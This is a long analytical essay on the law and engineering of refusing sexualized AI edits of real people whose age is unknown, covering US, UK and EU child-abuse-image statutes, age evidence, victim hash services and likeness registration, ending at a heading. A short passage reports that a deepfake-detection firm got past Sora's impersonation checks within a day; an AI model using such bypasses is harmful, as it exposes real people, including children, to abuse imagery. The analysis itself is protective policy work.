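Section 2252A gives defendants several affirmative defences, which the defendant must raise and prove. Two of them concern the people used to make the picture. One applies if the picture was made using actual people engaged in the conduct and all of them were adults at the time, as in a film like Little Lupe's. The other applies if the picture was made without using an actual minor. A defendant who relies on either must notify the court and the government at least 14 days before trial.

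The defence that no actual minor was used would help someone who made the singer's picture. An ordinary viewer may see a child, which brings the picture within (8)(B), but the maker can produce the concert photograph and show that she was 30. American law here starts from appearance and then lets actual age override it. A rule-writer who copied this approach would end up restoring the picture once the singer proved her age. The defence would not cover a picture from a model trained on images of real children if a court held that training "uses" those children, a question the statute does not address.

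Congress barred this defence in cases under (8)(C), since making a picture from a photograph of a real child plainly uses a minor. It did not expressly bar the defence about adult performers, so someone who put a child's face on a picture of two adults could argue that everyone who engaged in the conduct was an adult. Judges would have good reason to resist this reading because it would undo much of (8)(C), but the appeal rulings discussed below do not settle the point.

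Neither defence applies to a separate offence that Congress added in 2008. It covers knowingly distributing an "adapted or modified depiction of an identifiable minor", or producing one with intent to distribute it. The maximum sentence is 15 years and there is no minimum, while a first offence of distributing child pornography under the general provision carries five to 20 years.

### Why the Supreme Court rejected a test of appearance

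The wording of (8)(B) replaced a provision of the Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 that covered any picture that "is, or appears to be, of a minor". A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry challenged the earlier provision, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002, reproduced on FindLaw).

American governments can ban obscenity, which the Court defines partly by community standards and partly by a lack of serious artistic or other value. They can also ban child pornography that is not obscene. The Court had allowed this in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) because making such pictures abuses children and each new copy harms the child again. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority in 2002, reasoned that neither ground applied to pictures made with young-looking adults or with computers alone, because such a picture "records no crime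 and creates no victims by its production".

In *Ferber*, the Court had even recommended a lawful alternative, writing that a film-maker who needed a teenage character could use an adult "who perhaps looked younger". A ban based on appearance would have removed that alternative and exposed film versions of *Romeo and Juliet* to prosecution if they contained one explicit scene.

The government replied that offenders could use the pictures to seduce children, that the pictures encouraged abuse, and that they sustained a market. It also warned that prosecutors would soon be unable to prove that any picture showed a real child. The majority found the link to later crimes too remote. It rejected the argument about proof because the government may not ban lawful speech merely to make unlawful speech easier to prosecute.

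Justice O'Connor agreed with the majority that Congress could not ban pornography featuring young-looking adults, but she would have upheld the ban on pornography featuring children generated entirely by computer. The singer's picture fits neither category. The singer is a real adult, but software made her look like a child, and she never agreed to appear. The 2002 case therefore gives only limited guidance on sexualized childlike edits, although its reasoning about how images are produced favours the person who made the edit.

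In 2003 Congress replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from" and rewrote the defences. The Court had called the old defence incomplete because it did not help people charged with possession or people who had used computer imaging. The new defences cover both groups. The Court had not decided whether a legislature may require speakers to prove that their speech is lawful, so (8)(B) still carries some constitutional risk.

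The challengers did not contest paragraph (8)(C). The majority said only that altered photographs of real children "implicate the interests of real children" and so are closer to the pictures in *Ferber*. Lower courts have since disagreed about how close they are.

### Altered photographs of real children

In *US v. Hotaling* (2011), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, the defendant had put the faces of six girls on pictures of nude adult women without the girls' authorization. There was no evidence that he had distributed the pictures, though he had prepared many as web pages labelled with the girls' first names. He argued that the pictures merely recorded his fantasies and that no child had taken part in anything sexual.

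The judges held that the First Amendment did not protect the pictures. The bodies belonged to adults, but the girls were the only recognizable people. They faced damage to their reputations and suffered from knowing what a trusted adult had done with their photographs.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, reached the same result in *Doe v. Boland* (2012), with a much more sympathetic defendant. Dean Boland, a lawyer and technology expert, wanted to show juries that people accused of possessing CSAM might not know that it was real. According to the opinion, he took pictures of children from a stock photography site and put their faces on the bodies of adults performing sex acts. The children's parents found out and sued.

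In *Doe et al. v. Boland* (2012), the Sixth Circuit held Boland liable despite his good intentions. The judges compared the pictures to defamation and said they differed from other child pornography "in degree of injury but not in kind". They upheld damages of $300,000 for two children, the ABA Journal's *6th Circuit* reports.

An earlier ruling in the same dispute contains the clearest judicial statement about the lower left cell. The ABA Journal's *Lawyer Acting as Expert Witness Violated Child Porn Law With Court Exhibits* quotes the judges as saying that Boland could lawfully have "morphed an image of an adult into that of a minor". He had made such pictures while preparing, and the judges wrote that the case would not have arisen if he had stopped there. They were describing an alternative Boland had, and were not deciding a prosecution over such a picture, but they drew the same contrast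 as the one between (8)(C) and the singer.

The Eighth Circuit disagreed about the Constitution in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), where a man had put a girl's face on a picture of an adult woman having sex. The court relied on *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about animal cruelty videos in which the Supreme Court had described child pornography as a special case because its market was "intrinsically related" to the abuse of children. The Eighth Circuit concluded that an altered picture that recorded no abuse of a minor was protected speech. It still upheld the man's conviction for distribution because it found that the law passed strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a restriction on speech.

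The Fifth Circuit gave the fullest answer to *Anderson* in *United States of America v. Clifford Laverne Mecham, Jr* (2020). A Texas man had put the faces of his four granddaughters on pornographic pictures and videos of adults, apparently to get back at his family for cutting off contact. The girls were between 4 and 16 in the photographs he used. A repair technician found the files on his computer.

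The Fifth Circuit held that a brief passage in a case about animal videos could not overturn decades of rulings that treated harm to a child's reputation and feelings as a reason for the ban. It also pointed out that if only records of abuse fell outside the First Amendment, many convictions for lascivious pictures that record no sexual act would be in doubt. Courts have long upheld such convictions, including one for pictures that a stepfather took with a hidden bathroom camera.

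That argument is hard to answer, but it does not fully refute *Anderson*, because an edit, unlike a hidden camera, does not intrude on a real child at a real moment. The disagreement also matters less in practice than it first appears to, since even the Eighth Circuit upheld the punishment for distributing an altered picture. Whether the law can punish someone who only keeps such a picture at home remains unsettled. New Hampshire's highest court protected that kind of possession in 2008, and the Fifth Circuit did not decide whether a privacy defence might apply, because Mecham had not raised one.

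An operator is seldom like that private possessor, because its service makes the picture and gives it to someone else. The First Amendment also restricts governments, not private companies, so an operator can forbid the singer's picture even if Congress could not make it a crime.

None of these rulings depended on a girl's face looking adult. Under the wording of paragraph (9), the girl at the bus stop is an identifiable minor because of her age, and the law still covered the pictures in *Hotaling* and *Mecham* even though the bodies in them were adult. Prosecutors would have a harder time proving that the person who made the edit knew she was a minor, which they would have to do if judges read "knowingly" here as the Supreme Court did in *X-Citement Video*.

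The conviction in *Mecham* depended on who the child was, but appearance mattered at sentencing. The trial judge had added time because the material was "sadistic", and the Fifth Circuit asked whether a reasonable viewer would think the picture showed someone being hurt as it was made. Because the body was obviously an adult's, intercourse alone did not meet that standard, and the court sent the 97-month sentence back for reconsideration.

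### Obscene pictures of children who do not exist

Federal prosecutors can also use Section 1466A of Title 18, which depends on the picture alone. The section, also from 2003, bans obscene depictions of minors, even if the minor does not exist. It covers depictions of any kind, so it could apply to the singer's picture if a jury found the picture obscene. In 2002, the Supreme Court assumed that apparent age may affect whether a picture offends community standards.

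On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, narrowed this route (ruling reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026). It upheld a trial judge's dismissal of a possession charge against a man accused of generating such pictures with AI. The judges held that, under a 1969 Supreme Court decision, he had a right to possess obscene material in his own home. The three other charges, for producing the pictures, distributing them and sending them to a minor, were not part of the appeal and remain.

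The judges expressed misgivings about applying a 2002 ruling to today's image generators, and two of them asked the Supreme Court for guidance. A federal trial court in Ohio rejected a similar challenge, according to the Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*.

The government conceded in *Anderegg* that no actual child appeared in the pictures, and the court distinguished altered photographs of real children in a footnote. The decision does not protect someone who edits a photograph of the girl at the bus stop. It may help someone who keeps the singer's picture at home, although the singer could answer that, unlike an invented child, she is a real person with interests of her own.

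### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish certain intimate images online, including "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. The Act protects people of any age, but prosecutors must prove different things for images of minors and images of adults.

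| | Adult in the picture | Minor in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The adult did not consent to publication | Not part of the offence |
| Harm or purpose | The publisher intended harm, or harm resulted | The publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone sexually |
| Public interest | The picture is not a matter of public concern | Not part of the offence |
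| Maximum prison term | Two years | Three years |

A 17-year-old's agreement is therefore not a defense, and prosecutors do not need to show that she suffered harm. Since the test is whether the identifiable person "is a minor", the girl at the bus stop counts as a minor however old she looks. If prosecutors wrongly believed that she was 22, the adult provision would still give her some protection, so a mistake about age matters much less under a law that covers both minors and adults.

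The Act has no clause like the one in the child pornography statute about using a person's "image as a minor", so an adult in St. Clair's position would probably have to rely on the adult provision even though the source image showed her at 14. The singer may face a different obstacle, because a picture that makes her look nine is a forgery only if a reasonable person would take it for an authentic picture of her, perhaps one from her childhood.

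The Act criminalizes publication, so it does not cover an edit that stays on the user's computer. Since May 2026, covered platforms have also had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, whatever her age.

### The impression a picture gives in UK law

British law gives much more weight to the picture. The *Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994* extended the law on indecent photographs of children to pseudo-photographs, which are images that appear to be photographs. If a pseudo-photograph gives the impression that the person shown is a child, the law treats it "for all purposes" as showing a child. The same applies if the "predominant impression" is of a child, even though some of the physical characteristics are an adult's.

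Under the predominant impression test, a jury can look at the singer's adult face, her childlike body and the setting and decide what the picture conveys as a whole, and her date of birth cannot change that decision. Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes in England and Wales, lists defences that include a legitimate reason for having the picture and ignorance of its contents, but not proof that the person was an adult.

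Parliament wrote the impression test only for pseudo-photographs. The test for an unedited photograph is whether the person was under 18, so the law would judge a picture of Little Lupe by her real age. But if she or another young-looking adult used AI to make a sexualized version of their own portrait, the result would be a pseudo-photograph. On the wording of the Act, it would count as a picture of a child if it gave that impression, whatever the person's actual age.

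The *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* uses nearly the same test for images that don't look like photographs, such as cartoons and drawings, and extends it to imaginary children. But these images must be pornographic and "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character", while a photograph or pseudo-photograph need only be indecent. The CPS's *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children* tells prosecutors to choose between the two laws by asking whether the image would look like a photograph if printed. A convincing AI edit would, so the stricter law on pseudo-photographs applies to it.

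### A 17-year-old who looks like an adult

The law in England and Wales is unsettled on whether a sexualized edit of the girl at the bus stop is an indecent image of a child. Her picture gives the impression of an adult, so it does not meet the impression test. The prosecution would have to argue that her actual age is enough.

There is a good argument that the offence covers an edited picture of a real girl under 18 even if she looks like an adult in it. The offence applies to an indecent pseudo-photograph "of a child", and a child is a person under 18. The impression test seems to be an addition, meant to cover pictures that would otherwise fall outside the law because nobody could point to a real child. It would be strange if a provision that widened the law also exempted someone who had edited a picture of a real child. Prosecutors might also argue that a lightly edited picture is still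 a photograph, in which case the impression test doesn't apply and her actual age determines whether she counts as a child.

The defence could answer that the definition of a child is expressly "subject to" the impression test, and that Parliament chose that test because a pseudo-photograph need not show a real person. If the body is invented and only the face is hers, it is less obvious whose age the court should consider. On this view, whether a pseudo-photograph shows a child depends on the impression it gives, and this one gives the impression of an adult.

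The prosecution's reading fits the purpose of the law better. But the CPS guidance does not address the case, so a rule-writer should not present the answer as settled. If a court rejected the prosecution's reading, the girl would have to rely on the intimate-image offences, which focus on consent.

Under the guidance, age is a question of fact for the jury, and the parties cannot call experts on it because the Court of Appeal held in *R v Land* (1998) that jurors need no help. American courts have taken a different approach. In *United States v. Hilton*, prosecutors called a doctor who used the Tanner scale to estimate the ages of the people shown. Little Lupe's trial shows the danger of such testimony, though a jury judging her age by sight could have made the same mistake.

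Even with expert opinion banned, nothing in the guidance rules out a birth certificate, which is evidence of a fact rather than an opinion about how someone looks. The certificate would matter only if the court first accepted that actual age counts.

### What the Crime and Policing Act adds

Until 2026 the UK punished people for AI-generated CSAM but not for having a model built to produce it. The government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a new offence of adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence targets people who optimize a model to make CSAM, for example by training it on abuse images or on the likeness of one child. According to the factsheet, it will not criminalize AI developers.

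The Act uses the existing definitions of pseudo-photographs and prohibited images, so it would cover a tool optimized to make childlike sexual pictures of adults. A tool aimed at 17-year-olds who look adult raises the same unsettled question as the picture of the girl at the bus stop.

A nudifying tool, which makes clothed people appear undressed, does not fit this offence well if its makers built it for pictures of adults. Ministers said in January 2026 that they would use the same legislation to ban such tools. The factsheet deals only with child sexual abuse material and does not describe that ban, so an operator would have to check the Act itself to find out whether it includes the ban and what the ban covers.

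### European definitions and their exemptions

The European Union's main law on the subject is Directive 2011/93, which sets out what member states must make criminal. It defines a child as any person under 18, and its definition of child pornography has four parts. The first two cover material that depicts a child in real or simulated sexually explicit conduct, or a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. The third covers the same kinds of material where it shows "any person appearing to be a child", and the fourth covers "realistic images" of a child with the same kinds of sexual content.

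Under the part on people who appear to be children, member states may exempt cases where the person "was in fact 18 years of age or older at the time of depiction". This sensibly protects performers like Little Lupe, but it could also excuse whoever made the singer's picture, because the singer was 30. Prosecutors in a state with the exemption could try to charge the picture as a realistic image of a child instead, since the exemption does not cover that part.

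For childhood photographs, the directive does not specify whether "at the time of depiction" means when the photograph was taken or when it was edited.

The directive arguably covers the girl at the bus stop as well. She is a child under its definition, and a convincing edit is a realistic image of her. But the phrase "realistic images of a child" also has to cover children who do not exist, and for them "child" can only describe an appearance. A court could decide that the word describes an appearance for real people too.

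The European Commission proposed a replacement directive in February 2024. The proposal would use the term "child sexual abuse material" and extend the last category to realistic "reproductions or representations", to cover deepfakes more clearly. The member states' governments agreed their position in December 2024 and the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2025, ahead of negotiations on a final text. The 2011 definitions apply until a new directive replaces them, and member states will then need time to change their own laws.

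The Council of Europe, a separate organization with a wider membership, has two relevant treaties. Its 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime covers a minor, "a person appearing to be a minor" and "realistic images representing a minor", but countries may opt out of the last two. The treaty's explanatory report includes altered pictures of real people among the realistic images, so a country can join the convention without criminalizing edits of innocent photographs. The 2007 Lanzarote Convention on protecting children from sexual abuse lets countries exempt the production and possession of realistic images only where the child does not exist. That rule is better for edited photographs because it keeps images of real children covered.

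### The EU's ban on nudifying systems

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the companies that supply or use them, so it can apply before anyone makes a picture. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and CSAM, and that the bans apply from 2 December 2026.

The ban on intimate imagery covers pictures of people who have not consented, so it protects both the girl at the bus stop and the singer, whatever their age. If the person has consented, the operator has to rely on the ban on CSAM, which raises the question of whose age makes a picture CSAM.

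The table shows how these laws apply to a sexually explicit edit of a recognizable person. "Not covered" means only that the law named in that row does not apply.

| Law | Minor who looks like a minor | Minor who looks like an adult | Adult who looks like a minor | Adult who looks like an adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US child pornography statute | Covered | Covered | Covered, but proof that no minor was used is a defence | Not covered |
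| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, if published | Covered if the purpose is abusive or sexual | Covered if the purpose is abusive or sexual | Covered without consent if the other conditions are met and the picture passes as authentic | Covered without consent if the other conditions are met |
| UK law on pseudo-photographs | Covered | Unsettled | Covered | Not covered |
| EU Directive 2011/93 | Covered | Arguably covered | Covered, but member states may exempt it | Not covered |
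| Budapest Convention | Covered unless the country has opted out | Unclear, and countries may opt out | Covered unless the country has opted out | Not covered |
| EU AI Act bans | Covered | Covered without consent, otherwise unclear | Covered without consent, otherwise unclear | Covered without consent |

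## Finding evidence of actual age without identifying everyone

An operator can establish that the girl at the bus stop is a minor without learning her name. A caption that gives her school year would be enough. Often there is no such caption, and the operator has to decide how much further to look and how much to trust what it finds.

The table lists the main sources of evidence, roughly from least to most intrusive. Some sources concern the person's age when the photograph was taken, and others concern her age when it is edited.

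| Evidence | Age it bears on | Can it show a minor? | Can it show an adult? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user says | Either, depending on the wording | Usually | Rarely |
| Captions and visible context | At the photograph | Often | Weakly |
| Date of the photograph | At the photograph | Only with a birth date or current age | Only with a birth date or current age |
| Public figure's birth date | At the edit, or at the photograph if the operator can date it | Yes | Yes, if the photograph has a reliable date |
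| Victim's report or image hash | Usually at the photograph | Yes, as an unproven claim | Weakly |
| Likeness registered by its owner | At the recording | Only if minors can register | Yes, if registration includes an age check |
| Identity document | At the edit, or at the photograph if the operator can date it | Yes | Yes, if the photograph has a reliable date |

Apart from the edited picture itself, only the user's words give much evidence of how old the person in it looks, for example when the user asks the editor to make someone look 12. Without such wording, the operator has to look at the edited picture.

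### What comes with the request

A user who writes that a picture shows his niece at her 15th birthday party has given her age in the photograph. If he writes that his girlfriend is 24, he has probably given her age today. An operator that records both statements as "age" could clear a photograph taken when the girlfriend was 16.

Any user can claim that the person in a photograph is an adult. OpenAI asked for a more formal statement in March 2026, when it let users of its video generator, Sora, upload photographs of friends and family. Users first had to attest that the people shown had consented and that they themselves had the rights to the pictures, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). An attestation adds no independent evidence about the person in the photograph, but it makes a lie easier to punish because the user can't claim to have misunderstood.

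Captions and visible objects usually relate to the day the photograph was taken. They can mislead, since an adult may wear a school uniform to a party and a woman of 30 may repost her prom picture. TP recommends that platforms document such clues by region because their meaning differs between cultures.

An editor built into a social network, as Grok was on X, may also have the original post and the birth date the poster gave when signing up. Because children who want to join early have a reason to claim to be older, a registered age of 16 is good evidence that the poster is a minor, but a registered age of 20 is weak evidence that the poster is an adult. The registered age doesn't help if the poster is not the person in the picture.

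### Photograph dates and public birth dates

Phones and digital cameras normally store the date of a photograph in the file, but many websites remove it and users can change it. A scan of an old print may carry only the date of the scan. *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) describes Content Credentials, a signed record of a picture's origin that some Canon and Sony cameras and Google's Pixel 10 phone can attach. This record is harder to falsify than an ordinary date, but photographs from 2012 don't have one.

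A date becomes evidence of age when the operator also knows how old the person is now:

age at the photograph = age at the edit − years between the two

A woman who is 24 now was about 16 in a photograph taken eight years ago. If the operator has only the date of a social media post, it knows only that the photograph is at least that old. Someone who was 16 on the day of the post was 16 or younger in the picture, but someone who was 20 that day could have been 15 in it, because people repost old photographs. The date of a post can therefore prove that a person was a minor in the photograph, but not that she was an adult.

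The same calculation works for public figures, whose birth dates are often easy to find. The operator can take a name from the request or use software that recognizes famous faces. Either method can identify the wrong person, and published birth dates are sometimes wrong. As in the St. Clair case, even a correct birth date is of little use without the photograph's date.

An operator that refuses to depict public figures does not need their birth dates. Sora took this approach except for people who had registered their own likeness, but it did not always work. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent* that the actor's voice and likeness had appeared in Sora videos without his consent.

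### Reports and hashes from victims

The girl at the bus stop knows her own age, but she may hear about an edit only after it has spread. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs a free service called Take It Down for people who appear in sexual images from before they turned 18. People in any country can use it, even if they are now adults.

In the process NCMEC (2026) describes, the person answers a few questions and selects the image on her own device. The service then calculates a *hash*, a string of characters that identifies the file, and only the hash leaves the device. Participating platforms compare it with images on their services and can remove copies. NCMEC says nobody can reconstruct an image from its hash. The comparison does not work on encrypted services.

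NCMEC directs people whose images show them at 18 or older to StopNCII, a similar service for adults. StopNCII protects about 2 million images, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). Because the two services divide cases by the person's age in the image, the list that contains an image's hash indicates whether the person claims to have been under 18.

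Platforms that share hashes themselves have to make that judgment for the person. The Record reports that in May 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission sent letters advising large platforms to send hashes for minors to NCMEC and hashes for adults to StopNCII.

A Take It Down hash proves only that somebody made a claim, because the service asks for no personal information and nobody views the image at submission. NCMEC also manages hash lists of verified CSAM, and TP suggests that a match with such a list can support a judgment that the picture shows a child. Some hashes match only exact copies of a file, while others tolerate small changes but can still miss an altered copy or match the wrong picture.

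These services do little to protect an ordinary source image. Take It Down covers only nude, partially nude and sexually explicit images, so the girl could not use it for the photograph in her winter coat. The finished edit might qualify, but NCMEC tells people not to download sexual images to submit them, and to use the device that took the picture. If a classmate made the edit, she would not have that device and would have to report the image to NCMEC's CyberTipline instead. An April 2024 copy of NCMEC's *Participating Online Platforms* lists social networks and pornography sites but no image editors.

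An operator could adapt the method for complaints it receives. If the girl reports an edit and says she is 17, the operator can hash the source image and refuse any further sexualized edit of it. It doesn't need to keep her name or a measurement of her face. The hash would not block edits of a different photograph of her.

False complaints are easy to make anonymously. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) reports a warning from the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a US helpline for victims, that the TAKE IT DOWN Act has no safeguard against false complaints. A false claim that someone is a minor does little harm if an AI editor only blocks sexualized edits of one photograph, but it could do much more if the operator also closes the user's account. Harlan and colleagues also find the Act unclear about companies that build AI image tools but don't host users' content.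 An operator may therefore need a complaint procedure even if the law doesn't require one.

Google has a form for people to report that its AI tools have misused their likeness. They must take a selfie and pass a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. They must also be at least 18, so minors cannot use the form to report edits of themselves. A report can lead to action against the user who made the picture, but people who want illegal content removed must use Google's separate form for general content reports.

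### Likenesses that people register themselves

OpenAI's Sora app, launched in September 2025, let people register their faces before anyone could use them in a video, through a feature first called "cameos" and later "characters". A user recorded a short video of her face, then chose whether to keep the likeness to herself, share it with friends or let any Sora user make videos with it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Ostrovsky explains that a face scan and liveness check supplied the data for the videos and confirmed that the user was giving permission for her own likeness.

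Afterwards, she could see, delete or report any video she appeared in, including other people's drafts, according to OpenAI's March 2026 account. She could also withdraw permission at any time. An optional setting limited major changes to her appearance, which might have stopped some edits that made her look childlike.

At launch, Sora blocked videos of real people who had not registered, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). OpenAI also restricted uploads of images showing photorealistic people. Because the system relied on consent from the person whose likeness was used, it did not have to determine the age or identity of every stranger in a photograph.

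OpenAI barred children under 13 from all its products. It limited how others could use teenagers' likenesses and set stricter limits on what teenagers could make. It also applied tighter rules whenever a classifier detected a possible minor in an upload, including a registration video. That classifier could miss a 17-year-old who looked 22. A liveness check doesn't reveal a birth date, so unless OpenAI had some other sign of her age, it could have treated her registration as an adult's.

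After the March 2026 change, OpenAI relied more on the uploader's word, since the friends and relatives in the pictures no longer had to register. To compensate, it set stricter limits on videos made from these pictures than on those made with registered likenesses, and even stricter limits for "kids and young-looking persons". A 25-year-old who looked 16 would probably have faced the same limits as a child.

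OpenAI used a simpler rule for developers who connected their own products to Sora. *Sora 2 API*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes a restriction under which Sora rejected every input image with a human face. Such a rule needs no evidence of age or identity, but it also prevents people from repairing family photographs.

OpenAI tested Sora's safeguards with thousands of prompts designed to defeat them. The safeguards blocked 98.4% of unsafe adult sexual content that used someone's likeness, and wrongly blocked 2.4% of acceptable content in the same category. The published results give no separate figure for minors. Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, told Ostrovsky that it had got past the impersonation checks at registration within 24 hours. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a sophisticated system to do so and that it was strengthening its protections.

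Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora was using a great deal of computing power when OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would discontinue it. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled developer access to end on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

Google offers a similar system, called an "avatar", in which account owners record their face and voice so that Google can create videos of them. Android Authority (2026) reports that Google made it more widely available to paying Gemini subscribers in June 2026. Google added it to the video editor Vids in July, according to *Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar* (2026). Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar* tells users not to let minors record themselves. Owners can delete their recordings, but this does not delete videos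 they have already published.

According to Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*, users must be at least 18 to create an avatar in Gemini, and the feature isn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

Unlike an uploaded photograph, which may be old, a new recording shows the person as she is now. If the liveness check works, a user can't register a picture from an adult's childhood as her current likeness. Google's system can therefore give good evidence that someone is an adult, if its check on the account owner's age is sound. But a missing registration isn't evidence of age either way, because minors aren't allowed to register and most adults never will.

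### Identity documents

An identity document gives a birth date, which is better evidence of age than a face. The operator has to confirm that the document is genuine, that it belongs to the person shown, and that the photograph was taken after that person turned 18. If a 25-year-old submitted her genuine passport with a photograph of herself at 16, the photograph would fail the last check.

YouTube's likeness detection feature helps people find AI-altered videos of themselves. To use it, they must be over 18 and provide a government identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube says the check can take up to five days. The company stores their legal name and a template of their face for up to three years after they last sign in, unless they withdraw consent or delete their account.

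Many video creators objected to handing over a government document, according to TechRadar's *YouTube is rolling out its industry-first likeness detection tool*. People who accept such a check can use it only for themselves. The girl at the bus stop doesn't know that anyone has uploaded her photograph. If the editor asked the uploader for her passport, he would have a reason to obtain it.

### Why a face search is a poor answer

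An operator could try to find a person's age without asking anyone, by searching for the face in a large database and looking up the birth date of whoever matched. TP distinguishes this search from a check of a person's own claim, in which the software compares the face with one stored record. A search compares the face with everyone in the database, so it has many more chances to find the wrong person.

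Suppose each comparison with a stranger has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. A search through 100 million faces would then produce about 100 false matches on average. The operator could require a closer resemblance, but would then miss more correct matches, especially in blurred or old photographs. A false match with an older sister would be particularly dangerous, because the operator could rely on her birth date and approve a picture of a minor.

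The search would work worst for children. An ordinary 17-year-old is unlikely to be in a public database with her date of birth. If she isn't in it, any match would be wrong, and most of the people the software could mistake her for would be adults. A child's face also changes as she grows, so an old picture may no longer match her.

Filling that gap would require a database of the faces and birth dates of millions of children. Anyone who gained access to it could find out a girl's name from a photograph of her at a bus stop, so building it would be a strange way to protect children from image editors.

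Data protection law also limits such searches. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies to process biometric data to identify someone unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The user who uploads the girl's picture cannot give that consent for her. A face template made for identification counts as biometric data, though an ordinary photograph doesn't automatically. The EU's AI Act also bans AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. In the US, Illinois generally requires a company to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry.

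Age estimation intrudes less, but companies still have to justify their use of the photograph, since it is personal data.

YouTube shows how hard it is to limit face matching to people who have agreed to it. To find enrolled creators in new videos, its software also scans everyone else's face. YouTube says it immediately discards scans that don't match and can't identify people who haven't enrolled. It relies on consent for enrolled creators and on "legitimate interests", a different legal ground, for everyone else. This is much narrower than searching for every face by name, but it still involves processing the faces of children who haven't agreed to it.

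### Presuming that the person may be a minor

An operator can protect the person in a photograph without finding out who she is. If the source image appears to be a photograph of someone, the operator can treat that person as real. If it shows her face or another distinguishing feature, the operator can assume that people who know her would recognize her. US law similarly does not require prosecutors to prove an identifiable minor's identity.

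The operator then needs a default for when it doesn't know a person's age. TP advises platforms to err on the side of caution when age remains unclear. If "unclear" means that someone looks close to 18, the girl who looks 22 gets no protection. If it covers everyone for whom the operator has no good evidence of adulthood, the default protects her and every adult whose age the operator cannot confirm.

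Only the broader meaning answers the objection that an editor seldom knows anyone's age, because it protects the person in the photograph even when the operator has no evidence of her age. For a sexualized edit, the operator would start by presuming she may be a minor. A school year, a credible complaint or a post from before her 18th birthday would strengthen the case for refusal.

Evidence that rebuts the presumption must be tied to the person shown and establish their age when the photograph was taken. A boyfriend's statement that the woman shown is 22 would not be enough, nor would her current identity card if the photograph could be five years old. A new recording, together with a reliable age check, would meet both conditions. The rule must also require consent, because proof that a woman is an adult doesn't show that she agreed to the edit.

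The presumption should apply only where age affects the decision, and not to harmless edits such as removing a stranger from a holiday picture.

### The case against the presumption

Most uploaded photographs probably show adults, and if so, the presumption will be wrong about most people. This matters less for a refusal than for any report that follows it. TP says that law enforcement agencies want platforms to assess age more accurately before reporting to NCMEC, because they receive too many inaccurate reports. An operator that reported every presumed minor as a child would make this problem worse. An operator should record "age unknown" until it has evidence of the person's age.

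A more serious objection is that a rule meant to avoid identifying people may push them to identify themselves. An adult who wants a sexualized edit of her own photograph would have to record her face or show a document. Performers who work under stage names may have good reasons to refuse. Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, told Ostrovsky that anonymity makes rules about misuse hard to enforce. The presumption puts some of the burden of enforcement on adults who have done nothing wrong. An operator can reduce that burden by deleting the document after the check and keeping only the result, but some people will reasonably prefer to go without the edit.

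The presumption may also be unnecessary. Like any age test, it adds no refusals where an operator already bars all sexualized edits of real people. An operator that requires each adult pictured to register and consent in person may already have checked their age. The presumption has the most effect where an operator would otherwise accept the user's word that the person pictured is an adult and has agreed. That is a weak safeguard, and requiring consent from the person pictured would often be better because it also protects adults.

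Even so, I think the presumption is justified for sexualized edits wherever an operator allows them on a user's word, because wrongly approving one can put a sexual image of a child into circulation, which is worse than wrongly denying an adult a picture. For milder edits, such as putting someone in a low-cut evening dress, refusing everyone without proof of age would shut most adults out of ordinary fashion editing. It makes more sense there to presume that someone is a minor only when they look young or the context suggests it, as OpenAI did with its stricter limits for "young-looking persons". The girl who looks 22 would then be protected from the milder edit only if a caption, a complaint or some other evidence revealed her age.

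## Writing the combined rule and applying it to cases

An operator that presumes an unknown person may be a minor still has to decide how much evidence of adulthood is enough, and what else it requires before its editor makes a sexualized edit. Four candidate rules give different answers:

1. The *appearance rule*: refuse the edit if anyone in the output looks like a minor.
2. The *actual-age rule*: refuse the edit if any real person in the picture is a minor, or was one when the photograph was taken.
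3. The *either-age rule*: refuse the edit if anyone in the output looks like a minor, or if the probability that a real person in the picture is or was a minor exceeds a set threshold.
4. The *consent rule*: refuse the edit if anyone in the output looks like a minor, or if it sexualizes a real person whom the operator has not verified as a consenting adult.

All four cover only sexualized edits, so none of them affects a birthday card that makes a grandfather look like a schoolboy.

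### The best case for each rule

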